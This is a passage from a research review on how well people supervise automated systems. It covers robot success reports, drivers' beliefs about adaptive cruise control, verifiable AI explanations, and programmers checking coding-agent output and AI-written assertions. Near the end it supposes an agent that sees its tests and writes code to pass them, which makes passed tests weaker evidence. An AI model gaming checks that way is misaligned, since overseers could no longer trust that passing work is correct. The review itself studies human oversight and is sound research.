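People found that hard in the first experiment, in which 72 participants judged programs that played the video game Pong. Those who saw a program make a wrong move in a critical state trusted it much less. Those who saw a selection that left out an important state did not rate the program significantly lower than those who saw a correct selection. Almost half of the participants who had seen only correct moves still chose to take over in critical states like those the program had handled well.

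The second experiment compared two driving programs. The better one crashed about once every 700 time steps. The worse one crashed about once every 640 and also failed in some simple traffic situations. Sixty participants saw either ten critical states for each program, ten random states, or a minute of ordinary driving. They rated how likely they would be to take control in a series of new situations. Only those who had seen critical states rated themselves significantly more likely to take control from the worse program than from the better one.

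This is good evidence that well-chosen examples help people tell two systems apart, but weaker evidence that they help people catch failures. The main test averaged the ratings over seven critical situations, so it doesn't show whether people took control in the situations where the worse program would fail. Participants who had seen critical states were also less likely than the others to take control overall, even from the worse program. The examples may have prevented needless interventions but also made some necessary ones less likely.

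### Predicting whether a robot will succeed

A simpler way to inform a supervisor is to have the robot report its chances of success before it starts. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) recruited 155 people to guide a simulated robot past craters. Participants could drive it themselves, let it drive or abandon the mission. In some tasks, the robot first simulated the route 100 times and reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good".

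Teams that received these reports lost the robot in a crater significantly less often than teams that received none. They also abandoned more missions, including some that would otherwise have failed. Other participants received random reports, but Conlon and colleagues left them out of this comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit depended on the reports being accurate.

Telling people a robot's success rate does not make them good at predicting what it will do next. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied robots controlled by general-purpose models, which can attempt tasks that nobody has tested them on. They recruited 112 people online and showed them videos of 16 household tasks from published robot evaluations, such as moving a carrot from a sink to a plate. Before each video,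 participants saw different combinations of the robot's estimated success rate, a likely way it could fail, and the same two types of information for a similar task.

Only the estimated success rate significantly improved predictions of whether the robot would succeed, and people who saw it were right 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded at about 66% of attempts on average, so a person who always predicted success would have been right slightly more often. The comparison is a little unfair to the participants because they rated how much they agreed that the robot would succeed rather than answering yes or no, and Sheidlower and colleagues counted a neutral rating as a prediction of failure.

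Descriptions of likely failures did not significantly improve these predictions, but most participants considered the descriptions useful, and they may help in a way the study didn't measure. Someone who knows that a robot tends to drop vases can be ready to catch one, even if they can't predict whether the robot will drop a particular vase.

People also revise their expectations after watching a robot fail, and the kind of failure seems to matter. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 326 people chose between betting that a robot arm would put a plastic water bottle in a bin and betting on a coin toss. The researchers combined each person's bet and their confidence in it into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot). The table shows how the average score changed after people saw one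 failed attempt.

| What the robot did | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 |
| Froze before picking it up | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 |

The evidence for a difference between the failures became weak once Violette and colleagues corrected for running several tests. But 42% of the people who watched the robot throw away the flask and leave the bottle on the table said it had completed the task. Overseers can't learn from a failure they mistake for a success, and this failure did not lower people's expectations at all.

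After two successful attempts, 95% of all participants bet on the robot with at least moderate confidence. The study can't show whether that confidence was justified, because a person controlled the arm to stage every video and the robot had no success rate of its own.

### Checking what a robot has learned

People in those experiments watched or predicted a robot's actions, but a supervisor can also check the robot's information about its surroundings before it acts. In *Human-in-the-loop error detection* (Frijns, Hirschmanner and colleagues, 2024), 31 museum visitors arranged six objects on shelves for Pepper, a humanoid robot with a tablet on its chest. Pepper scanned the shelves and reported each object's location through speech, a picture on the tablet or both. Each visitor checked reports in all three formats for mistakes.

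Twenty-three visitors preferred speech and picture together, seven preferred the picture alone and one preferred speech alone. Some liked having the information confirmed twice. The study can't show that the combination helped people catch more errors. In 90.3% of the 93 interactions, visitors correctly judged whether Pepper had made a mistake, which left too few wrong judgments to compare the three versions.

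The 90.3% figure also includes many interactions with no object error to find. According to the cases Frijns and colleagues describe, Pepper's report contained an object error in about 38 interactions, and visitors fully identified the errors in 31 of them, or about 82%. In seven of those 31, the visitor told Pepper that its report was correct and mentioned the error only on a questionnaire afterwards.

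Visitors needed very little knowledge of the robot for this task because they had just placed the objects and knew what a correct report would contain. Many were curious about the robot anyway, and 11 said they had tested it, for instance by hiding one object behind another. Nobody hid an object completely in the first round, but visitors did so four times in the second and five times in the third.

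Frijns and colleagues call such mistakes "productive failure", because people provoke them to find out what a robot can do. This is a sensible way to build a competence model when errors are harmless, but it can also produce false theories. One visitor left a tin of solder beside the shelf, and Pepper reported it as being on the shelf. The visitor concluded that Pepper assumed the same objects were there every time. The error actually occurred because the software's boundary for the shelf was slightly too wide. The study did not test whether people who experimented more later caught more errors.

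### Does an operator need to understand a failure?

Once a robot has clearly failed, an operator may be able to fix the problem without knowing its cause. Banerjee, Gombolay and Chernova tested this in *A Tale of Two Suggestions* with 200 people, most of whom had little experience with robots. Participants had up to 20 actions to help a robot bring a cup to a couch after something had gone wrong. For example, a jug might be hiding the cup, or the robot might be mistaken about where it was. Each participant received suggested diagnoses, recommended actions, both, or neither.

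Recommended actions made people more likely to complete the task, with or without a diagnosis. Suggested diagnoses helped people identify the fault, but on their own they did not clearly help people fix it. The typical participant chose the best next action only half the time when every diagnosis was accurate, compared with 76% of the time when given accurate recommended actions.

So a novice can often respond well to a failure without understanding it, as long as they are given a sound recommendation about what to do. In this experiment, the researchers knew every fault in advance and could calculate the shortest solution. An operator who faces a new kind of failure may have no recommendation and would have to rely on a diagnosis. Experts may also make better use of diagnoses than these participants did.

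Some groups received wrong suggestions at certain steps. Banerjee and colleagues think that a diagnosis may protect people from following bad advice, and they recommend showing both a diagnosis and a recommended action. But they did not statistically test whether having a diagnosis changed the effect of wrong advice. The diagnosis was also wrong whenever the recommended action was, so people never had a correct diagnosis that could help them spot a bad recommendation.

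### Measuring knowledge and detection together

Few robot studies measure both how accurate a person's mental model is and how many failures that person catches, and none of the experiments described above compares the two directly. Research on shared mental models can leave out the person's knowledge. *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*, by Gervits, Thurston and colleagues, found that human-robot teams did better when the robots shared a knowledge base with each other, but it did not test what the human knew about the robots.

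The safe-set experiment comes closest, because it estimated people's beliefs before they started supervising. McPherson and colleagues used the points that participants had marked to predict that robots adapted to each person would cause 55% as many needless interventions as the standard robots, and the actual figure was 58%. These beliefs therefore predicted one kind of supervisory error fairly well, at least on average. A similar experiment could include people who overestimate the robot and count how many undetected obstacles each one fails to remove.

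## Drivers' knowledge of automated cars and their response when the car fails

Experiments with partly automated cars come close to this kind of test. Researchers can quiz drivers about a car's limits or choose what to teach them, then make the car fail at a set point and time the response to a fraction of a second. The outcome is easy to judge, since a driver either avoids the obstacle or hits it. Drivers also already have most of the necessary task knowledge. Anyone with a licence knows, for example, that a car shouldn't speed up towards a motorcycle. This makes it easier to see how their beliefs about the car affect their response.

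Many of these experiments use adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a chosen speed and a chosen distance from the vehicle ahead. Manufacturers offer it as a convenience, not a safety system, according to *How Does Adaptive Cruise Control Use Impact Driver Behaviors, Mental Models* (Aldugom, Izen and colleagues, 2025). It does not steer, and it may fail to detect stationary objects, motorcycles and vehicles that are not directly in front.

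### Drivers who knew the limits of cruise control

*The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* (Gaspar, Carney and colleagues, 2020) compared drivers who understood adaptive cruise control well with drivers who didn't. The researchers gave 231 people a four-question quiz. Those with three or four right answers could join the "strong" group, and those with one or none could join the "weak" group. To widen the gap, the researchers had the strong group study diagrams of situations the system can't handle, while the weak group learned only how to switch it on, set the speed and turn it off.

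After a practice drive in a simulator, the 78 participants took a longer test, on which the strong group averaged 93% and the weak group 66%. The groups differed most in their knowledge of the system's limits, on which the strong group scored 92% and the weak group 47%. The strong group scored 94% on the system's functions and the weak group 79%. Even so, 92% of the weak group felt they understood the system better than before, nearly as many as in the strong group (95%).

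Participants then drove for about 40 minutes with the system on. In three events, the system did not respond to the hazard. A vehicle ahead either changed lanes, revealing a slow motorcycle or a work zone, or drifted towards the edge of the road and out of the system's view. In a fourth, the system detected a vehicle travelling at 30 mph and slowed down for it. Drivers could cancel the system by braking or using a lever.

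| Event | Did the system respond? | Drivers who cancelled it | Correlation between test score and time taken to cancel | Collisions (strong group, weak group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow motorcycle | No | More in the strong group | −.35 | 2, 5 |
| Work zone | No | Nearly everyone | −.36 | 0, 0 |
| Off-centre lead vehicle | No | Similar in both groups | −.31 | 1, 0 |
| Slow vehicle | Yes | More in the strong group | Not significant | None reported |

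The negative correlations mean that drivers with higher scores cancelled the system sooner. Test scores account for roughly 10% to 13% of the variation in timing, based on the squared correlations. Across the three events that the system missed, drivers in the weak group who cancelled it also came significantly closer to the obstacle (p = .04). The evidence that the groups differed in how long they took to cancel was slightly weaker (p = .07). Drivers who left the system on had to change lanes to avoid a collision, and the weak group was not significantly slower to do so (p = .11).

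The collisions provide little evidence that the two groups differed. Seven people hit the motorcycle, and five of them were in the weak group. If both groups had been equally likely to hit it, a split at least this uneven would occur about four times in ten.

The slow vehicle helps show whether the strong group knew more or was simply more suspicious of the system. Drivers with higher scores cancelled faster only when the system had missed something, as one would expect if knowledge helped them recognise a failure. But the strong group also cancelled more often when the system was working. Nine of its members left the system on, compared with 16 in the weak group. General wariness may therefore have played a part. However, the car was approaching much slower traffic, and Gaspar and colleagues say that neither cancelling nor leaving the system on was obviously safer.

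A bigger problem is that the researchers did not assign people to the groups at random. Eighteen members of the strong group had driven a car with adaptive cruise control, compared with three in the weak group. Practice at taking over from such a system might explain some of the difference. Gaspar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate what people already knew from what the training added.

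### Failures that drivers could foresee

Comparing the same people in different situations avoids that problem. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to identify predictable failures, then exposed them to both predictable and unpredictable ones, which included failures caused by mechanical faults or software errors. Drivers put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner when they could predict the failure. They also changed where they looked in the 30 seconds before the failure.

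This fits the idea that a competence model helps drivers watch the right place before anything goes wrong. But a predictable failure also gives the driver a visible warning, which may have helped in addition to the training. A comparison with an untrained group facing the same failures would have shown how much each contributed.

People who already use adaptive cruise control in their own cars may also have wrong ideas about it. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) had 26 drivers, some of them regular users, drive in a simulator once with the system and once without it. Each time, the drivers came upon a stationary vehicle in their lane. The risk of collision was higher with the system on, for both users and non-users. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* also found that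 drivers responded to hazards later when the car was steering and controlling its speed than when they drove it themselves.

Among the regular users, beliefs about how the system would behave in this situation correlated strongly with the safety margin they kept, although the study had too few users to be certain of the correlation's size. Their trust in the system made no difference to the margin. After the failure, drivers' mental models became more accurate but their trust did not change, which is further evidence that mental models and trust are separate.

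### Training that contradicted the car

Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) varied drivers' beliefs and the car's abilities separately in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, a study for the US road safety regulator. They modified a car so that its automatic steering had two settings. The better setting kept the car in the middle of the lane and handled most curves. The worse one let the car wander between the lane markings and needed help on curves.

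The 96 participants were told either that they would probably need to intervene in the steering or that they might need to in rare circumstances. Half drove a car that matched what they had been told, and half drove one that was better or worse.

Participants first drove for about 45 minutes on public roads and then went to a test track, where they sometimes texted or watched a video while the car drove. On the seventh run, a safety driver with hidden controls in the back seat unexpectedly steered the car over the edge of its lane for half of the participants. For the other half, the car in front swerved away, revealing another car that had braked from 40 to 20 mph.

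Neither the training nor the quality of the steering affected response times. In the second event, several drivers from all the groups watched the slow car ahead without braking because they wanted to "see what the car would do". The adaptive cruise control slowed their cars.

This result is a weak test of whether knowledge helps, so it does little to contradict the simulator study. The training differed only in what it said about steering, which was irrelevant to the drivers who met a braking car. Neither description warned that the car might steer out of its lane for no visible reason. Drivers had also spent about an hour learning from experience with the car before the surprise. Some drivers did not react in an obvious way, so Russell and colleagues measured how long each event took to end, which in the braking event could depend on the cruise control.

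The training did affect how ready drivers were to intervene. Those who had heard the more favourable description were more likely to take their hands off the wheel on public roads, whichever steering they had, and to have them off just before the surprise. A false belief about the car's abilities can therefore change how a driver behaves before anything fails, even if it doesn't measurably change the response in a particular emergency.

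### Crashing with eyes on the obstacle

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) is the most serious challenge to the idea that telling people about a system's limits is enough. It reports three experiments on a Swedish test track with 106 drivers, all Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving. Each followed another car for half an hour, at up to 70 km/h, while the automation steered and kept its distance almost perfectly. The lead car then swerved to reveal either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, about three seconds before the test car would hit it.

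In the first experiment, 30 drivers received only brief instructions to supervise a car that braked by itself. More than a third looked away from the road for over eight seconds at least once, and one fell asleep.

In the other two experiments, the car did not brake or give a warning, so the remaining 76 drivers had to avoid the obstacle themselves. All of them had learned beforehand that the system had limits and that they might have to intervene. Some read a two-page manual. Others, usually days before the drive, had half an hour of classroom training that explained that the car might not detect objects in the road. All of them received reminders if they looked away too much, and some were also reminded to hold the wheel.

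| Instruction | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Watch the road | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Classroom | Watch the road | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Classroom | Watch the road | Car | 3 of 15 |
| Classroom | Watch the road and hold the wheel | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Classroom | Watch the road and hold the wheel | Car | 5 of 15 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but holding the wheel did not reduce crashes. The differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance.

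Victor and colleagues call the explanation an expectation mismatch, meaning that the drivers saw the obstacle but wrongly predicted that the car would deal with it. Victor and colleagues compare this to two badminton players who let the shuttlecock fall between them because each expects the other to hit it. On this account, looking at a threat is necessary but not enough, because the driver must also understand that the car will not act.

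A later analysis of the same 76 drivers supports this account. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used video to identify when each driver first looked surprised, touched the wheel and began to steer. They then compared drivers who reported high trust in the car to handle the obstacle with those who reported low trust, leaving out four who were in between.

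| | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.6 seconds before the obstacle | 7.3 seconds before |
| Hands on the wheel, if not there already | 1.2 seconds before | 2.4 seconds before |
| Start of steering | 1.1 seconds before | 1.9 seconds before |
| Crashed | 21 of 46 | 0 of 26 |

Drivers in both groups had about the same median reaction time to the obstacle, because they glimpsed it on a curve before the lead car hid it again. But the high-trust drivers' median time to begin steering was 0.8 seconds longer, and a car at 70 km/h travels another 16 metres in that time. About half of the drivers who crashed never steered.

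Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay with predictive processing, a theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and responds when a prediction is wrong. An obstacle looks larger as the car approaches, and a driver in full control brakes or steers when it seems to grow faster than expected. A driver who expects the car to brake can see the same growth without alarm, because the car might be about to brake. By the time the obstacle is so close that the car should already be braking, it may be too late to steer.

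Some high-trust drivers did not crash, so expectation can't be the whole explanation. Those who crashed tended to show surprise later than those who didn't, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Drivers also rated their trust after the event, when those who had just hit something may have wanted to explain why they hadn't steered.

### Did the drivers who crashed have an accurate mental model?

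Drivers who had learned the system's limits still failed to act in these crashes, but what a driver has learned may not match what the driver expects when an obstacle appears. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 95% of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them that it might not. Even if these drivers could have stated the system's limits in a quiz, they acted on a false belief about what the car would do, so their crashes do not show that an accurate mental model is not enough.

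The crashes are therefore better evidence that instruction can fail to give drivers an accurate working model than evidence that such a model doesn't help. However, three of the 16 drivers who crashed after classroom training said they had realised early on that they needed to intervene. If they remembered correctly, they had the right expectation and still did not act in time.

Half an hour of smooth driving may have undone what the instructions taught. Some drivers said they trusted the car because it had stayed in its lane and kept a good distance from the car in front. This was good evidence that it could follow a road and a moving car, but almost no evidence that it could handle stationary objects, because the drivers had not encountered any. They seem to have treated the car's ability as a single quantity, as people did with the AI that answered trivia questions.

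Drivers did not need a very accurate model of the car to avoid the crash, because a small doubt would have been enough reason to steer. The confidence threshold for trusting a language model's answer applies here too. If a crash is 99 times as bad as a needless swerve, the driver should steer unless they are at least 99% sure that the car will avoid the obstacle. Drivers could also wait to see whether the car braked, as several did in the American study, but on the Swedish track they found out too late for this to help.

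The experiments can't show how much the instructions helped, because every driver who could crash had received some, and those with the least instruction were in a car that braked by itself. Without instructions, the crash rate might have been far higher than 28%, or about the same. The setting may also have caused some crashes. Two of the five drivers who crashed after reading the manual said they had chosen not to intervene, and some comments suggested that hitting something in a controlled test probably wasn't dangerous.

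The drivers in the simulator study had advantages over those on the Swedish track. They had studied the system's limits and answered questions about them on the day of the drive. They also met several hazards, while the drivers on the track met one after the car had performed almost faultlessly for a long period. The simulator drivers' knowledge may therefore have been easier to recall when they needed it, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these conditions mattered.

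### Knowing the limits or assuming that the car can cope

A quiz score can also misrepresent what a driver believes. For *Exploring Factors Related to Drivers' Mental Model* (2024), Huang, Wang and colleagues surveyed 287 Chinese drivers on how strongly they agreed with 49 statements about their own cars. Of the statements, 34 described real functions or limitations and 15 described ones that did not exist. A driver who agreed with every statement would be right on 69% of them, even if they couldn't tell the true ones from the false ones.

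Huang and colleagues therefore used signal detection theory to separate sensitivity, or real knowledge, from a bias towards believing that whatever a statement describes exists. Drivers rated their agreement from 1 to 6, so the researchers turned each rating into a degree of belief:

r = (rating − 1) ÷ 5

A rating of 5 gives an r of 0.8. If the statement is true, this counts as 0.8 of a hit and 0.2 of a miss. If it is false, it counts as 0.8 of a false alarm and 0.2 of a correct rejection. Adding these up over all the statements gives the rates needed to calculate d′ and c.

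Drivers' trust in the system was more closely related to this bias than to how much they knew. Teaching drivers a few more facts may do little to reduce excessive trust if they still assume that a modern car can handle most things. The survey measured trust and knowledge only once, so it can't show whether the bias causes trust or results from it. It also didn't include observations of anyone driving.

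The bias has opposite implications for the two kinds of statement. A driver who readily believes in functions that don't exist may wait too long to take over, while one who readily believes in limitations that don't exist may take over too often. The greater safety concern is a driver who readily believes in functions but is reluctant to believe in limitations.

The weak group in the simulator study roughly fits this pattern, scoring 79% on functions but only 47% on limitations. We can't tell from these scores whether its members lacked specific facts or assumed the system could do most things. The distinction matters on the road because a driver can memorise that the car may not detect a motorcycle and still assume it will cope with a rubbish bag.

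The same distinction may help explain why trust predicted crashes on the Swedish track but made no difference in Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues' simulator. The Swedish drivers rated how much they had trusted the car to handle one obstacle, which is close to asking what they had expected it to do. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues measured trust in the system separately from beliefs about how it would behave in the critical situation, and only those beliefs were related to the safety margins regular users kept.

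## Checking the work itself

The drivers on the Swedish track had to predict what the car would do, because by the time its failure was obvious it was often too late to steer. Someone who receives a finished piece of work has less need to predict. They can find a wrong sum without knowing whether a person, a calculator or a language model produced it, and they can run a test that exposes a bug without knowing how the code's author works. If overseers can check the work directly, they may need task knowledge and time but no mental model of the AI.

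The case is strongest for answers that are hard to find but easy to check. It takes some searching to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 do. Some programs produce a proof along with each answer. A short, simple checker confirms the proof, so nobody has to trust the long, complicated program that found the answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a version for language models by Amit and colleagues (2025), in which a model has to prove each answer to a fixed checking procedure. The procedure must reliably reject wrong answers whatever the model does, so the guarantee doesn't depend on any belief about the model.

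### Explanations that let people verify an answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses a similar idea to explain why AI explanations so often fail to improve people's decisions. It argues that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Most explanations instead describe how the AI reached its answer.

Their main example is a maze. An AI says there is a valid path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either solve the maze or take the AI's word for it. If the AI draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm the AI's claim but can't refute it, because a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that no valid path exists. The explanation needed also depends on the question. If the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest, the person can check its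 answer by comparing the shortest paths to all three, but not from a path to the recommended exit alone.

The same type of explanation can therefore work for one task and fail for another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm. But a film review with highlighted praise may still be negative, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

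On this view, whether an explanation is faithful matters little for a single decision. An AI could find the exit by one method and draw the path by another, and the path would be just as easy to check. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people build a better model of the AI over time.

Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation enabled verification in five tasks, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 others, there was no such gain. In the remaining three there was a gain, but it also occurred when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The division may be less clear-cut than it looks, because Fok and Weld classified the studies after the results had been published, and they say that verification is a matter of degree. Two studies of multiple-choice questions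 about long texts ended up on opposite sides.

Even a perfect check doesn't guarantee a good result. Suppose the AI is right in a share a of cases, and a person working alone is right in a share h. If the person always knows whether the AI is right, and solves the problem themselves when it isn't, then

joint accuracy = a + (1 − a) × h

In Fok and Weld's example, the AI is right only 10% of the time, and two people each detect all of its errors. The person who is right 80% of the time on their own reaches 82% accuracy with the AI's help. The person who is right 50% of the time reaches only 55%, because they can correct fewer of the errors they detect.

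Overseers can still use a mental model of an AI's competence to decide which answers to check. Fok and Weld describe a person who knows that an AI rarely gives false positives, and so accepts its positive answers and scrutinises only the negative ones.

### Newer tests of the argument

If Fok and Weld are right, people should catch more errors with the source material than with an AI's account of it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three science news articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw only an explanation from a second AI, which usually defended the answer. The last three columns of the table are calculated from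 the study's average accuracy and acceptance rates.

| What people saw | Seconds per judgment | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Right answers flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 74% | 9% | 2.0 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 81% | 16% | 1.9 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 40% | 2% | 1.8 |

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but people who saw the explanation caught only about half as many errors. Their d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, was nearly as high as the others', so they seem to have missed errors mainly because they were less suspicious. The estimate is rough because d′ is sensitive to small changes when the false-alarm rate is as low as 2%. The disadvantage was clearest for answers that summarised or listed several things. For simple facts, the type of support made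 no significant difference to accuracy.

In the previous experiment, the people who saw explanations had no access to the article, so the results can't show what happens when someone has both. In *Show me the evidence*, an experiment by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), all 208 participants could open two documents for each claim that an AI had judged true or false. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Explanations did not significantly change how often people used the AI's verdict, which fits the idea that they add little once people can check the evidence. But participants still used 35.7% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 73.4% of the right ones. Because everyone had the documents, the study can't show how many more errors people would have accepted without them.

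An explanation also adds little for people who can already work out the answer. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 undergraduates judged a language model's answers to competition-style mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification, a difference of about four judgments out of some 150. Language models that had to judge the answers without working through the problem improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when they saw the justification.

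Zhu and colleagues then used these model judges to compare justifications from seven AIs. The most accurate AIs tended to give justifications that were less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, and the problem was mostly in the justifications for their wrong answers. A more capable AI may therefore make fewer errors, but each may be harder to catch. Rewriting the justifications in a different style didn't help, but adding outside information did, such as a comparison with other attempts at the same problem.

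The way an AI presents its working can make checking easier. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 students ten solutions to school mathematics problems. Students who saw an interactive diagram of the steps judged 85.6% of the solutions correctly, compared with 73.5% for students who saw ordinary text. However, nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%. Better evidence is that students with the diagram found the faulty step 85.2% of the time, compared with 66.1% for those with text. Adding structure doesn't always help, since in the study of GPT-5's reasoning by Lim and colleagues, errors were harder to find in a format with a plan than in plain steps.

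### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

All of these experiments gave people something specific to judge, but someone who supervises a coding agent usually has to decide what to test. *Looks Fine to Me* examined how well people do this. Its 36 participants each used an agent for six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, had a silent defect in another and failed visibly in the third. Participants could submit their work only after it passed automatic checks that they couldn't see. The researchers warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality. Silent defects passed the checks, but visible failures didn't, and a comment then told the participant what was wrong.

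Participants readily identified the visible failures. They resolved only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the study had a result, or 39%.

| How far participants got with a silent defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Started a task with a silent defect | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
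| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Resolved it | 26 |

Participants resolved the other two defects without this kind of targeted checking. They failed to resolve 43 defects, mostly because they chose the wrong check and rarely because they did no checking. For 23 of the 43, they ran only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In six cases they relied on the automatic checks alone, in five they tested for a different problem, in five they had the evidence but didn't see what it meant, and in four they recognised the defect but didn't fix it.

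One of the tasks shows why the choice matters. The agent had to write code that calculates what each member owes by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The defective code also ignored refunds. The amounts below are made up.

| Test | Correct total | Total from the defective code |
|---|---|---|
| A $50 approved charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 approved charge and a $20 cancelled charge | $50 | $50 |
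| A $50 approved charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

The second test is sensible and relevant to the task, but it can't reveal this defect because the code handles cancelled charges correctly. Only a test that includes a refund will expose it, but a participant could also find it by reading the code.

Nine of 12 participants resolved the refund defect, the highest rate of any task. Only one of 12 resolved a defect in code meant to merge overlapping class times. The code also merged back-to-back classes, so a class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 became one class from 9 to 11. Some of the difference could be because the billing task explicitly includes refunds, while a tester may have to think of checking back-to-back classes unprompted.

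Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of these failures. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 (79%) of the 43 missed defects with ratings. Time was a better indicator, as participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. On the tasks they resolved, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. But fixing a defect also takes time, so the longer times don't prove that slower checking would have caught more.

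Visible failures may have made people more careful for a short while. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure.

### Did knowledge of the task matter more than knowledge of agents?

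Participants who rated themselves as better Python programmers resolved more silent defects. The rate was 17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones (rank correlation ρ = .34). Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This looks like good evidence that overseers need to know the task rather than the AI, but there are several reasons for caution.

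Experience with agents doesn't guarantee an accurate mental model of them. Regular users of cruise control still held false beliefs about where it fails. The study didn't measure what participants believed about the agent. The groups were also small, with six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The beginners faced about 12 silent defects in total, so one more success would have raised their rate from 17% to 25%. The researchers also planted the defects, so knowing what mistakes real agents make may have helped participants less than it would at work.

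Overseers can use what they know about an AI to choose what to test. Someone who knows that an agent tends to confuse similar categories has a reason to test refunds separately from cancellations. Participants may have used this kind of knowledge in the second round of the experiment. After seeing how their first-round solutions had done, they resolved 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. They may have learned that this agent's code could pass the automatic checks and still be wrong, which is a simple competence model. They may also have become better at the tasks or begun to expect tricks from the experimenters, as one participant said afterwards that there "might be a trap in the questions".

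Knowledge of the AI also affects what a successful test means. A failed test proves that something is wrong, whoever wrote the code, as long as the test itself is right. A passed test is only evidence, and its strength depends on the kinds of mistake the author makes. Let q be the share of an agent's programs that are defective and k the share of those defects that the tests catch. If correct programs always pass, then

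chance of a defect after passing = q(1 − k) ÷ [q(1 − k) + (1 − q)]

Suppose one program in ten is defective. If the tests catch 80% of the defective ones, a program that passes has about a 2% chance of being defective. If the agent could see the tests and wrote its code to satisfy them, they might catch only 20%, and the chance rises to about 8%. The overseer sees the same passed tests in both cases, and so needs to know something about the agent to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

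### Judging the checks that an AI writes

If choosing a good test is the difficult part, an AI could write the tests, but the overseer would then have to judge whether they are right. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, and judged whether the assertion described the function correctly.

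They accepted 74% of the correct assertions and rejected 49% of the incorrect ones, with average confidence of about 4 out of 5 in both cases. They did better than guessing, because they rejected only 26% of the correct assertions, but they still distinguished correct from incorrect assertions poorly (d′ of about 0.6).

The example that misled the most people used a function that returns the items two lists share, without duplicates. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns a single 1. The faulty assertion required two 1s, so it would have raised an error about a correct result. Only 10% of participants who saw this assertion rejected it, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

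Comments that explained the assertions in plain English didn't improve accuracy, even when they were exactly right. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required were worse than exact ones, and made people more confident than no comment at all. This is consistent with Fok and Weld, since restating an assertion doesn't show whether the assertion fits the function. In a follow-up study in which ten programmers thought aloud, those who suspected an assertion was wrong often worked through an example that would break it. They mostly did this to confirm their suspicion, so they were less likely to test a plausible assertion this way.

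Kaufman and colleagues also found no evidence that programming experience, Python skill or use of language models predicted accuracy. This weakens the case that proficiency explains who catches defects, although the two studies used different tasks and both relied on broad self-ratings. People who know a programming language well may not be especially good at finding the case that breaks a rule. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions, and newer models may make fewer or less obvious mistakes.

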